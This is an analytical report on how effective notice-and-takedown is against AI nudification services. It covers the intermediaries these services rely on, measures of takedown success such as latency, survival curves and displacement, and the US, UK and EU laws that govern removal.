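# How effective notice-and-takedown is against nudification and other AI-enabled abuse services

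## What a nudification service depends on

A nudification service is a website, app or chat bot that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make nude or sexual images of a real person from an uploaded photograph. It produces synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person that are made or altered with AI and created or shared without that person's consent. Researchers also use "synthetic NCII" (non-consensual intimate imagery) or "SNEACI" for much the same thing, and newspapers often use "deepfake pornography". Most of the people depicted are women and girls. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such websites and found that 19 specialised in undressing women.

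Operators of nudification services build little of what they use. They buy a web address from one company, rent computers from another, take payments through a third, and find customers through search engines, social networks and app stores. A company whose product an abuse service uses is an intermediary. An intermediary that many abuse services need and cannot quickly replace is a chokepoint. A notice is a report asking a company to remove content or stop serving a customer. Short of a lawsuit or a police complaint, notices are the main tool that victims and charities have.

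Suppose a pupil runs a classmate's photograph through a nudification site and posts the result on a social network. An image notice is a request to the social network to remove that post. A service notice is a request to a company that supports the site, such as its host or payment processor, to drop the operator as a customer. Removing the post does not close the site to other pupils, and the classmate's picture can stay online even if the company drops the operator.

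Reporting an image and reporting the service that made it also call for different evidence. A moderator at the social network can open the post, and the person shown can state that she never agreed to it. A hosting company has to judge a customer's whole business, and the site's terms of service sometimes forbid the use its front page advertises. Half of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined had terms requiring the consent of the person in the photograph.

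The definition of a nudification service has no sharp boundary, because ordinary editing software can do the same job without advertising it. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested 155 face-swap apps from the Apple and Google stores by asking each one to put an AI-generated face onto an AI-generated nude body. Seventy percent had no technical safeguard against this, and none described itself as a nudification app. Researchers who count services draw the line in different places. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* counted a service only if its analysts had high confidence that it offered synthetic nude images or if it openly advertised them, and it tested none. Anyone sending a takedown notice about a service has the same difficulty, since an app that never mentions undressing has no advertisement to cite as evidence.

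### One customer's path through a service

In July 2024, Gibson and colleagues opened each of their 20 sites in a fresh browser session and worked through it from the landing page to deleting an account. They recorded what the sites offered and charged, but they uploaded no photographs and so could not judge the quality of the images. Their record, combined with later studies, is enough to trace what a typical customer does.

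A user first finds the service through a search result, a link in an article ranking such tools, a social media post or an advertisement. A search engine could drop the site from its results, and an advertising platform could refuse the advertisement and close the account that placed it. If the service is a phone app, the user installs it from Apple's or Google's app store. The store could remove the app, which would stop new downloads there but would not by itself delete copies already on phones.

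When he opens a website, three more companies come into play, and people who send notices often confuse them:

- A registrar sells a domain name, the address that a visitor types, and keeps its registration active. If it suspends the name, the address stops working, while the site's files stay where they were.
- A host is the company whose computers store those files and run the site's software. If it ends the contract, the site goes dark until the operator installs a copy somewhere else.
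- A content delivery network relays and protects a website's traffic, often without storing the original site. If it drops the customer, the site loses that protection but may still be running on its host.

A few large infrastructure companies supply most nudification sites. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harms, found nothing to suggest that these companies know what the sites do. A notice about a site may therefore be how a provider first finds out.

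Next he signs in, often with an account he already has. Twelve of the 20 sites offered Google sign-in in 2024. A year later Lakatos and Mantzarlis, writing for the investigative outlet Indicator, found it on 53 of 85 sites. Google or any other sign-in provider could block a site from using its login button. That would be less convenient for the customer but probably wouldn't keep him out, because most sites also accept an email address and four of the 20 let him begin making images without an account.

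Seven of the 20 sites showed the user a statement about consent as he uploaded the photograph, and none checked whether it was true. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a more direct test from the end of 2026, in which Indicator gave ten sites a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. No site rejected it on content grounds, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the face was invented, the test could not show whether any site refuses photographs of particular real people, but nobody has documented such a filter on these sites.

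Nudification services now use an image model to generate the nude image. In the most common method, called inpainting, the software marks the clothed part of the photograph and the model fills it with a body that is likely given its training and matches the pose, skin and light of the rest. The image is harmful because the face is real, even though the body is invented. Eighteen of the 20 sites offered this kind of undressing, nine could also place the person in a sexual scene, and one relied on face swapping.

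Who could withdraw the model depends on how the service gets it. Many sites say they are built on open models, which anyone can download. Indicator found at least two sites sending photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but model-sharing websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai can at least delete versions adapted for sexual images. A service that rents its model is easier to disrupt. Five of the 20 sites sold access to their own model through an API, a connection that lets another site send in photographs and sell the results under its own brand. Cutting off one such supplier would disable every storefront that relies on it, but a complainant usually cannot tell who the supplier is.

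Some sites charged before the first result. Eight of the 20 first gave a free nude image, always blurred or heavily watermarked, and charged for a clean one. The average price at the cheapest paid tier was 31 US cents an image. Payment processors, the companies that handle card or wallet payments and pass the money to the seller, could close a site's account. Most of the sites also took cryptocurrency, which weakens that threat.

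Last, he downloads the file. If he keeps it on his phone, no company has a published image to remove and no one can send an image notice, even if the person depicted later learns of it. If he posts it, the platform can delete it. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes output that carries the service's watermark or a referral link that pays whoever shares it. Once published, such an image advertises the service, but it also helps the person reporting it identify which service to name in a service notice.

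Some images end up on websites that exist to show them. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) covers a study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale, who checked 400 candidate web addresses in early 2026. They found synthetic intimate imagery on 88 and judged 38 of those to be dedicated to it. An image notice is poorly suited to such a site because the company receiving it wants the image up. The complainant has to turn to the site's host, registrar and other suppliers, much as with a nudification service.

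### How large the trade is

The ISD survey, the widest published count, identified 181 websites in March 2026. Together they averaged about 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The largest site had more than 9 million, over a fifth of the total.

ISD built the list by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms related to "nudify", "undress" and "deepfake", then following outgoing links from the sites it found. It also ran keyword searches across social media posts and collected the links shared in them. A researcher then checked that each candidate offered a way to make sexualised images. ISD included face-swap sites, image and video editors and clothes-changing tools that could be used for this. It left out AI companions (chat partners with an invented personality) and generators of AI pornography, because many of those invent their characters and need no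 photograph of a real person. Like Gibson and colleagues, the ISD team generated no images, so its list is based on what the sites offered and how they described themselves.

ISD says the true number of tools is almost certainly higher than its count of 181 sites. The list includes only websites that people can reach through an ordinary search or a shared link, so it omits phone apps and chatbots on the messaging service Telegram, where ISD separately found at least 36 bots dedicated to nudification. The search terms ISD gives are in English, so sites advertising only in other languages were presumably harder to find. When ISD scanned the 181 sites automatically, 154 responded.

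The traffic figure is also uncertain. It comes from SimilarWeb, which estimates visits from a model rather than observing them directly, and which had no data for 21 of the sites. A total across sites also counts a person more than once if he tries several of them. One business may also run several sites. Among the 28 sites that ISD examined most closely, shared icons, addresses and contact details pointed to at least 12 groups of sites under common operators.

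Totals from different surveys are a poor measure of growth, because the surveys cover different sites and some count visits while others count visitors. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* reports almost 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The 2026 list has nearly six times as many sites but only about twice the traffic, which is roughly what a longer list would produce if a few large sites receive most of the visits. The ten largest sites in ISD's data received 161 million visits in the three months to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. For October 2026, Mantzarlis reports more than 38 million visits worldwide to the biggest sites on Indicator's list. The lower figure could reflect a decline or only a different set of sites.

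A survey of commercial websites also misses people who make these images without any service. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on the forum 4chan where users post photographs and others return sexual images of the people in them, generally for free. They identified 24,105 synthetic images and videos. About 56 percent depicted people who were not celebrities, according to an automated classifier that was 88 percent accurate on a test set. Most of the videos came from Wan, an open video model, and the largest share of the images came from the Stable Diffusion family. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer doesn't need a web host or payment account that could be shut down. The forum can still delete their posts, and model-sharing sites can still delete the adapted models they download.

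### The wider map

Following one customer shows only the companies he deals with. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the supporting technology more fully, using more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, journalism, laws and platform rules. It sorts the technology into 11 categories with five roles.

| Role | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
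| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces | Image collections scraped from the web; Stable Diffusion; nudification sites and general chatbots |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | Social networks; sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores | Forums that teach the methods; Google and Bing; social media advertising; the Apple and Google stores |
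| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms; critical service providers | GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai; cloud, domain-name and sign-in companies |
| Monetization | Payment processors | Card companies, PayPal, cryptocurrency |

The map includes more than the nudification site itself. It also covers parties that customers never see, such as the platforms where developers store code and models. One of its categories is too broad for sending notices. "Critical service providers" covers cloud hosting, domain names and sign-in, but each of those companies controls something different, so a notice has to ask each for a different action. The map also doesn't rank the categories. Ding and colleagues included a technology when several independent sources documented its part in the abuse, which shows that it plays a part but not how much abuse would stop if it were withdrawn. They leave for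 future work the knock-on effects of intervening at one point and the question of which models power which nudification apps.

### Other abuse services that use AI

Tools and services for making sexual content or deepfakes are also available outside nudification sites. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. About 83 percent of them offered features that make deepfakes possible, and some sellers would train a custom model for sexually explicit images. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Daffalla and colleagues describe earlier research on companion apps that let a user build a sexual chat partner from photographs of any real person, without that person's consent. They also found that about two thirds of face-swap apps included other deepfake tools, such as voice synthesis or turning a still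 picture into video.

Researchers have measured takedowns almost entirely for nudification services and the images they produce, so conclusions about freelance sellers, companion apps or voice-cloning tools are drawn by analogy, which is closer for some than for others. A companion app that sells subscriptions through a phone's app store depends on much the same companies as a nudification app. A freelancer depends on a marketplace to display the listing, bring in buyers and handle payments, so a single notice to the marketplace could cut off all three.

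## How to measure whether a takedown worked

An evaluator needs a separate measure for each stage of a takedown. Somebody has to find the service or image and report it, and the company that receives the notice has to act. Afterwards the operator may bring the service back, and customers may go to a competitor while it is down. The table lists six measures in the order an evaluator would use them.

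| Measure | What it counts | What the evaluator has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Time until report | Days from first appearance online to the first notice | The date the item first appeared |
| Takedown latency | Time from a notice to the removal of what it reported | The time of the notice, then repeated checks |
| Compliance rate | Share of valid notices that lead to removal within a stated period | Every notice, including those that failed |
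| Time until return | Days from removal to re-hosting, the return of a removed service or image at another address or with another provider | A rule for recognising the same service or image |
| Displacement | Movement of users or operators to other services after one closes | Use of the other services, before and after |
| Remaining use | Use of all the services together after the takedown | A list of services compiled the same way each time |

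Most of the evidence on these measures comes from takedowns of child sexual abuse images and of phishing sites, which imitate a bank or other company to steal passwords. The numbers don't apply to nudification services, because a phisher can profit from a site that lasts a few hours, while nudification operators want customers to come back. The measurement mistakes are much the same, though.

### Time until report and takedown latency

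It is hard to measure how long material was online before it was reported, because nobody was monitoring it yet. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021) describes software that crawls the web for known abuse images and sends removal notices. The Centre can measure how long each removal takes after its notice, but it doesn't know how long the image was online before the crawler found it. For a website, the earliest possible start date is when the operator registered the domain name, though the operator may have owned the name for months before using it.

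Leaving out the time that sites spend undetected can make a takedown programme look far more effective than it is. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) followed 395 phishing sites on free web hosting that impersonated one online retailer's brands. On average, the 240 sites that the retailer knew about lasted 4.3 hours, while the 155 it had missed lasted 114.7 hours. An evaluator with only the retailer's own reports would have concluded that such sites last about four hours on average.

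Some sites are never reported. The same paper studied fake escrow companies, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Web searches for 81 odd phrases that recurred on such sites found an average of 9.8 domains per search, and the volunteers who hunt these sites had listed about 2.4 of those 9.8.

Published figures for "takedown delay" may also use different starting points. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the time from when a user posted illegal content to when the platform removed it, and estimated averages from 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube. Most platforms report a median of under 24 hours from notice to action. These figures can both be accurate if posts go unnoticed for weeks. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports an average of 11.5 days from detection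 to deregistration for phishing domains, although the heading above that figure refers to the time between registration and deregistration.

The mean and median time to removal can differ widely, so the choice of average matters. For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) checked 1,695 ordinary phishing sites twice an hour. The mean lifetime was 62 hours and the median 20. More than half of the sites had gone within a day of the report, while one lasted over 17 weeks. The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. The median is then e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). With the fitted values for lifetimes in hours, μ = 3.01 and σ = 1.47, the median is 20 hours and the mean about 60. Moore and Clayton suggest that the lifetimes follow this distribution because a removal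 depends on several independent conditions, such as whether anyone has detected the site and whether its host has dealt with phishing before.

Few sites have a removal time close to the mean, but reporting only the median hides the slow cases. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found a median removal time of one day and a 90th percentile of 42 days, so a tenth of the items took at least 42 days. Two of the providers it dealt with had a median of one day, but the 90th percentile was one day at the first and 138 days at the second.

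It can be hard to tell whether a site has been removed. PhishTank, a volunteer database of phishing reports, regularly listed sites as live when a generic advertising page had replaced them. To avoid this error, Moore and Clayton stored a fingerprint of each page and watched for changes. They also retried failed connections for at least 48 hours so that a brief outage didn't count as a removal. Different ways of checking the same list can also produce different counts. ISD found that 163 of the 181 nudification sites in its survey appeared accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, while its automated scan got a response from 154.

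A product may also keep working after its listing is removed, as with apps already installed on phones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of AI models whose built-in refusals have been removed, counted about 2.4 redistributed copies for every original, so deleting the original barely changes what people can download. The most direct check is to try the product, as Indicator did with its picture of an invented person.

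### Items still online when the study ends

Some reported items will still be online when a study ends, and leaving them out can make the average removal time look too short. Moore and Clayton's 2008 paper used logs from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reports of child sexual abuse images, covering 2,585 websites. By April 2008, 2,531 of them had removed images at least once, after 562 hours on average. Counting the time elapsed so far for the 54 that never had raises the mean to 719 hours, although they make up only 2 percent of the sites. The true mean is even higher, because those 54 sites had not yet removed the images.

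If an item is still online when monitoring ends, the evaluator knows only that it lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Dropping censored items makes takedowns look faster than they are, and treating them as permanent failures makes them look less effective.

A survival curve deals with this by estimating the share of reported items still online after each number of days. The usual method, Kaplan–Meier, counts a censored item for as long as someone was watching it and then drops it from the calculation. Suppose a charity reports ten services over a month and then stops checking, having watched the earliest for 30 days and the latest for only 5. The figures below are invented.

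| Day after notice | Online and under observation | Removed that day | Observation ends, still online | Estimated share still online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 90% × 7/9 = 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 70% × 5/6 = 58% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 58% |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 58% × 3/4 = 44% |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 44% × 2/3 = 29% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29% |

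On day 7, the charity was watching six services and one came down, so the share still online fell by a sixth. The six don't include the service last seen on day 5, because nobody knows whether it was still online on day 7.

The curve drops below half on day 14, so the estimated median latency is 14 days. Using only the six services that came down would give a median of 4.5 days, and treating the last check on each unfinished case as its removal would give 8.5 days. The Canadian Centre includes unfinished removals at their elapsed time, so the long delays it reports are, if anything, understated. Counting all four unfinished cases as permanent failures would raise the estimated share still online at day 30 from 29 to 40 percent, even though the charity watched two of them for ten days or less.

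*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) applied the method to rule-breaking extensions in the Chrome Web Store. Few of the extensions Google had already removed had lasted more than a decade. Including the extensions still in the store as censored cases gave an estimate that 6 percent would last that long.

The method assumes that observation stopped for reasons unrelated to the item's chances of removal. It would mislead if sites dropped out of the sample because they had begun to block the evaluator's checks. The end of a curve also rests on very few cases. In the table, the fall from 44 to 29 percent is a single removal among three services. Fitting a smooth curve doesn't solve that. Truong and colleagues used an exponential curve, which assumes the same chance of removal every day. It matched the short delays, but more posts than predicted survived for very long periods, so they call their own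 averages optimistic.

### Compliance rate and time until return

The compliance rate for any period is how far the survival curve has fallen by the end of it. In the invented example, the rate is 30 percent within 48 hours, 42 percent within a week and 71 percent within 30 days, so a rate without a stated period means little.

The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. The Canadian Centre's system sends a new notice every 24 hours until the image disappears, and between 2018 and 2020 it sent 3.8 million notices about 626,110 items, roughly six for each. If every notice counted separately, one image whose host ignored thirty notices would count as thirty failures. Counting items avoids that, but an operator who runs many sites could still skew the result. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), which tested messages to the owners of non-compliant websites, weighted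 its results so that owners of many sites could not dominate them. The same correction would matter for nudification services, since some of the sites share an operator.

Some datasets include only successful takedowns. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied 28,000 phishing domains and kept only those that a registrar or registry (the organisation that runs an ending such as .com) had taken down within a month of their appearance on a blocklist. This helped identify domains that criminals had registered themselves, but it means that the data cannot yield a compliance rate and that the removal times leave out the slowest cases. Because the definition covers only valid notices, a company can also raise its own rate by rejecting difficult notices as invalid. An evaluator should therefore decide which notices are valid before sending them.

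The next measure is how long the item stays offline after removal. In the Internet Watch Foundation's logs, images reappeared on 41 percent of the websites within 24 weeks. Moore and Clayton calculated lifetimes from those logs only up to the first removal, so their 719-hour average excludes the time images spent online after reappearing. *Effective Notification Campaigns* notes that basic survival analysis allows one remediation per website and assumes that a fixed site stays fixed, so it also misses reappearances.

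Measuring returns requires a rule for matching what reappears to what was removed. The Canadian Centre counts an image as returned only if an identical file appears on the same provider's service at a new address. By this rule, 48 percent of the media it sent notices about had already been the subject of a notice to that provider. The true share is probably higher, because a resized picture would count as new. For nudification services, the rule could require the same name, the same page design or evidence of the same operator. A strict rule will miss services that return under a new brand and make the time until return look longer than it was. A survival curve of time until return can include services that haven't returned by the end of the study as censored observations.

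### The share of time a service is available

Time until report, latency and time until return combine into one figure. Suppose that a service goes through the same cycle again and again. It is online for d days until someone reports it, and for r more days until a company removes it. It is then offline for g days until it returns. One cycle lasts d + r + g days, and the service is available for d + r of them, so the share of time for which it is available is

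A = (d + r) / (d + r + g)

If the cycles vary in length, the formula still gives the long-run share, provided that d, r and g are means. Over many cycles, total time online is the number of cycles multiplied by the mean time online, and likewise for time offline. Medians would give the wrong answer because they don't reflect the long tail, where much of the time online accumulates.

The numbers in this table are again invented.

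| Case | d | r | g | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 2 | 3 | 22/25 = 88% |
| Instant removal | 20 | 0 | 3 | 20/23 = 87% |
| Report after 5 days | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7/10 = 70% |
| Return after 60 days | 20 | 2 | 60 | 22/82 = 27% |

The starting case assumes the company takes 48 hours to act on a report. The US Take It Down Act gives covered platforms the same limit for removing reported intimate images, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Acting immediately instead would gain one percentage point. Keeping the service offline for one more day would gain more than three, as much as reporting it five and a half days sooner.

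A deadline does more when a company is slow, but perhaps less than one would expect. If removal took 14 days in the starting case, the service would be available 92 percent of the time, and a 48-hour limit would lower that to 88 percent. The deadline matters much more when reports come quickly and returns are rare. With a report after one day and a return after 60, cutting removal from 14 days to 2 lowers availability from 20 percent to 5. These conditions are closer to what a victim faces when she spots her own picture on a platform that blocks repeat uploads than to what a charity faces when it pursues a website whose operator can copy it to a new host over a weekend. Truong and colleagues make the related point that a legal deadline covers only the time after notification.

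Some evidence from phishing points in the same direction. Nosyk and colleagues compared registrars and found little relation between how quickly they removed domains and how many malicious registrations they attracted, while each dollar off the price was associated with a 49 percent increase in those registrations. They suspect that even a short-lived phishing site earns back its costs. A nudification service probably needs longer, so takedown speed may matter more there.

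The formula has no separate term for refusals, so if a company ignores a notice, r has to include the time spent on reminders or on finding another company to ask. Suppose each attempt has an even chance of success and each failure adds ten days. An average of one attempt fails before one succeeds, so the mean r rises from 2 days to 12, and availability in the starting case rises from 88 to 91 percent.

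It also fails when the service has several mirrors, which are copies at other addresses. If each of n copies is available for a share A of the time, independently of the rest, at least one is up for 1 − (1 − A)^n of the time. With three copies each available 27 percent of the time, at least one would be up 61 percent of the time. Moore and Clayton spent eight weeks in 2007 watching a phishing gang that worked this way, and its sites failed completely only once. New machines appeared as fast as old ones disappeared. The removal of the gang's machines was almost uncorrelated with the removal of its domain names, which suggested that hosting companies and registrars were hardly cooperating. The formula overstates availability if all the copies sit with one host, since a single notice could then close them together.

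The formula also leaves out the gradual loss of customers, because it treats a service as the same after every return. Direct visits, in which someone types the address or opens a bookmark, made up 52.4 percent of the traffic to the ten largest sites in ISD's survey. A new address breaks those bookmarks, and some customers won't look for it. A service could therefore be online 88 percent of the time and still be shrinking. It could also be online all the time and earn nothing, if payment companies have dropped it. For a published image, the formula can instead overstate how well a takedown worked, because most people may see the image in its first hours. This is why Truong and colleagues' simulations show such large benefits from very fast removal.

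### A fall at one site and a fall in total use

In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney seized the domain names of twelve sites that hosted sexual deepfakes of more than 1,200 people (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). Visits to those addresses will have collapsed, which helps anyone whose images were easiest to find there. But that drop is not evidence that people are watching or making less of this material, because the visitors may have gone elsewhere. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos) describes a trade in which some services shut down while the rest adapted.

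Following displaced users is difficult. Cui and colleagues found that posters on 4chan shared links to more persistent and less visible spaces, so an evaluator who watches only public sites will undercount the movement. Takedowns can also discourage operators who weren't targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of operations that spread malware, cites earlier research that found some regions benefited from a takedown elsewhere while others saw more crime.

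Measuring how much use remains after a takedown means adding up use across all services, so a longer list of sites can be mistaken for growth in the trade. The opposite error, which is easier to miss, can happen when search engines delist nudification sites. A survey that relies on search engines will then find fewer sites, even though they are still running and their regular customers still have the addresses. Repeating the original search unchanged prevents only the first error.

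Comparing two independent lists of services gives an estimate of how many both have missed. Moore and Clayton tried this in 2008 on websites that recruited people to launder stolen money. Spam emails sent to one of the two researchers advertised 44 sites for one fake employer. Public lists contained 18, of which 14, about 78 percent, were also in the emails. If the emails included the same share of all the sites, the total was 44 × 18 / 14, or about 57. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that the lists are independent and that the set of sites stays fixed, and Moore and Clayton acknowledged that theirs did not. Two lists of nudification services that both began with a Google search would overlap too much, making the estimate too low.

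Even perfect counts before and after a takedown don't show what would have happened without it. The evaluator also needs to compare against similar activity that follows the same seasons and trends but that the takedown did not affect. Suppose, with invented figures in thousands of monthly visits, that one service closes and comparable websites outside the trade grow by 10 percent over the same period.

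| | Before | Expected without the takedown | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| All other services | 400 | 440 | 470 |
| Total | 500 | 550 | 470 |

Counting only visits to the closed service gives a fall of 100 percent, while comparing total visits to all the services before and after the takedown gives a fall of 6 percent. Compared with the total expected without the takedown, visits fell by 80,000, or about 15 percent. The other services gained 30,000 visits beyond their expected growth, so roughly a quarter of the closed service's traffic moved to them.

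The result then depends heavily on the comparison group. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses other kinds of pornography on the same forums. The comparison becomes misleading if displaced users move into that group or if the same enforcement campaign reaches it. The length of the study also matters. *Marked for Disruption* cites a finding that most takedowns of networks of hijacked computers had minimal effect after about six weeks, so an evaluation that ends after a month may record a success that soon disappears.

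## Which companies must act on a notice

How often a company complies with notices depends partly on whether the law requires it to. A host that drops a nudification service may only be enforcing its own terms of use, in which case it could legally have ignored the notice. Citing a legal duty gives a company more reason to comply, but only if the duty applies to that company. The table shows the main laws as they stood in early December 2026.

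| Law | Who must act | What starts the duty | Time limit | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published images** | | | | | |
| US Take It Down Act, section 3 | Covered platforms | A valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act, as amended in 2026 | Services where users share content; search services | A report of an intimate image | 48 hours | 10% of worldwide revenue, or blocking | Amendment became law on 29 April 2026 |
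| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services, including platforms | A notice that makes the illegality clear | None fixed | 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
| **Services that make images** | | | | | |
| California AB 621 | Operators, and companies that knowingly or recklessly help them | For suppliers, evidence about the customer | 30 days | $250,000 in statutory damages | In force since 1 January 2026 |
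| Minnesota HF 1606 | Operators of sites and software | No notice needed | None | $500,000 per violation | On hold since 2 October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and professional users of the AI system | No notice needed | None | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| UK Sexual Offences Act, section 66I | Anyone who makes or supplies the tool | No notice needed | None | Criminal conviction | Police guidance issued 15 October 2026 |

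### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent. Section 3 requires covered platforms to remove such images on request, and gave them a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces section 3. Its guidance for businesses confirms that the Act covers "digital forgeries", including images made or altered with AI, as well as real photographs (FTC, 2026).

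A request has to meet four conditions before the clock starts. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists them:

1. the signature, which can be electronic, of the person shown or of someone authorised to act for them;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual;
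4. contact details.

Under the signature rule, a charity that finds an image of a stranger cannot send a valid request until that person, or a child's parent, authorises it. The platform may still act on an unauthorised report, but the 48-hour limit doesn't apply. Anyone calculating a compliance rate under the Act should keep a copy of each request and record when it was sent, because a platform can answer a complaint about delay by pointing to a missing link or signature.

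Within the 48 hours, the platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Orrick notes that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means. Cropping or resizing a picture changes the digital fingerprint that software uses to recognise exact copies. Perceptual hashing, which compares how images look, can catch altered versions, and Orrick advises platforms to consider it, but the Act covers only identical copies. A victim who finds a cropped version would be wise to send a new request. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's notices suggest that repeat uploads are common enough for this to matter.

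### Which sites count as covered platforms

The Act covers platforms that serve the public and meet at least one of two tests. The first is that the platform primarily provides a forum for content that users create, such as messages, videos or images. The second is that it regularly acts in the course of business to "publish, curate, host, or make available content of nonconsensual intimate visual depictions". The Act excludes internet access providers and email. It also excludes sites that consist mainly of material their owners selected, unless they meet the second test.

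A social network plainly passes the forum test, but the test is harder to apply to companies with many products. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, conclude that the test seems to apply service by service, so a forum can be covered even if it is a small part of a company's business. They add that it is unclear how broadly the FTC will read the word "service". If a company like Apple received a notice, its duty to remove an image from a service where users share pictures would not oblige it to remove a nudification app from its store.

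A gallery site that exists to display sexual deepfakes may fail the forum test if its owner uploads everything himself, but it passes the business test because publishing such images is its business. Enforcement is difficult when the owner lives outside the United States and hides his identity. A valid request is still worth sending, because a documented refusal gives the FTC evidence to act on.

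The most doubtful case is a generator that shows each result only to the customer who ordered it. Such a site is hard to call a forum. On the business test, the FTC could argue that the site "makes available" an intimate image when it delivers the file, and "hosts" it if the file stays in the customer's account. But the Act gives people a right to request removal of images *published* on the platform, and sending a file to one customer is not publication in the ordinary sense. The person in the photograph also can't practically use this right, because she can't locate an image she has never seen. The FTC's case is much stronger if the site has a public gallery or creates links that anyone can open.

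Even if the FTC won that argument, the operator would have to remove particular images after valid requests, but section 3 would not require it to stop making new ones.

### What the FTC has done

According to Orrick, the FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies on 11 May 2026 to remind them of the coming deadline. On 19 May the FTC (2026) announced that enforcement had begun and named 15 recipients of the letters. They included social media companies such as Meta, TikTok and X, the dating companies Match Group and Bumble, and the owners of the two main app stores, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. The same day, the FTC opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or has no process for making one.

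On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies that it did not name publicly. Its template warning letter, dated the same day, could be sent to any kind of platform and does not mention nudification, so it is unclear from the template whether any of the dozen ran such a service. In it, the FTC (2026) tells the recipient that staff have "reason to believe" the site is a covered platform and have identified potential violations, including the lack of a removal process. The agency asks for a reply within 48 hours about how the site will comply, mentions the penalty of $53,088 per violation, and says the letter is not a formal finding. It quotes both tests without explaining which one the site meets, so the question about private output remains unresolved. In a footnote, it cites a 2018 case in which it treated the disclosure of intimate images as a breach of its general consumer-protection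 law, which gives it a second legal basis for acting against sites that publish images.

Because the dozen recipients are anonymous, outsiders cannot check how many complied. In September the FTC was still inviting complaints. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to use the complaint site if a platform hasn't removed the image or responded after 48 hours. There appears to be no public record yet of the FTC suing a platform under section 3.

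The cases prosecutors have brought are against individuals. Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the Act's criminal part. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes the first sentence, 15 years for a man whose crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The sentence shows that courts will punish severe abuse, but it puts no direct pressure on platforms that are slow to answer requests.

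### Published images in the UK and the EU

Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It amends the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. The new duties fall on user-to-user services, where people share content with each other, and on search services, according to *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a human-rights memorandum from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The time limit is "as soon as reasonably practical" and at most 48 hours after a report, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*.

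The British and American duties differ in what counts as a breach. In Britain, a service must use "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" reported images, according to the House of Lords proceedings in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). A platform with a sound system might therefore miss the deadline on one image without breaking the law, whereas the FTC can seek a penalty for each violation. One late removal is useful evidence in Britain mainly as part of a pattern, so organisations that handle many reports are better placed than a single victim to show a failure.

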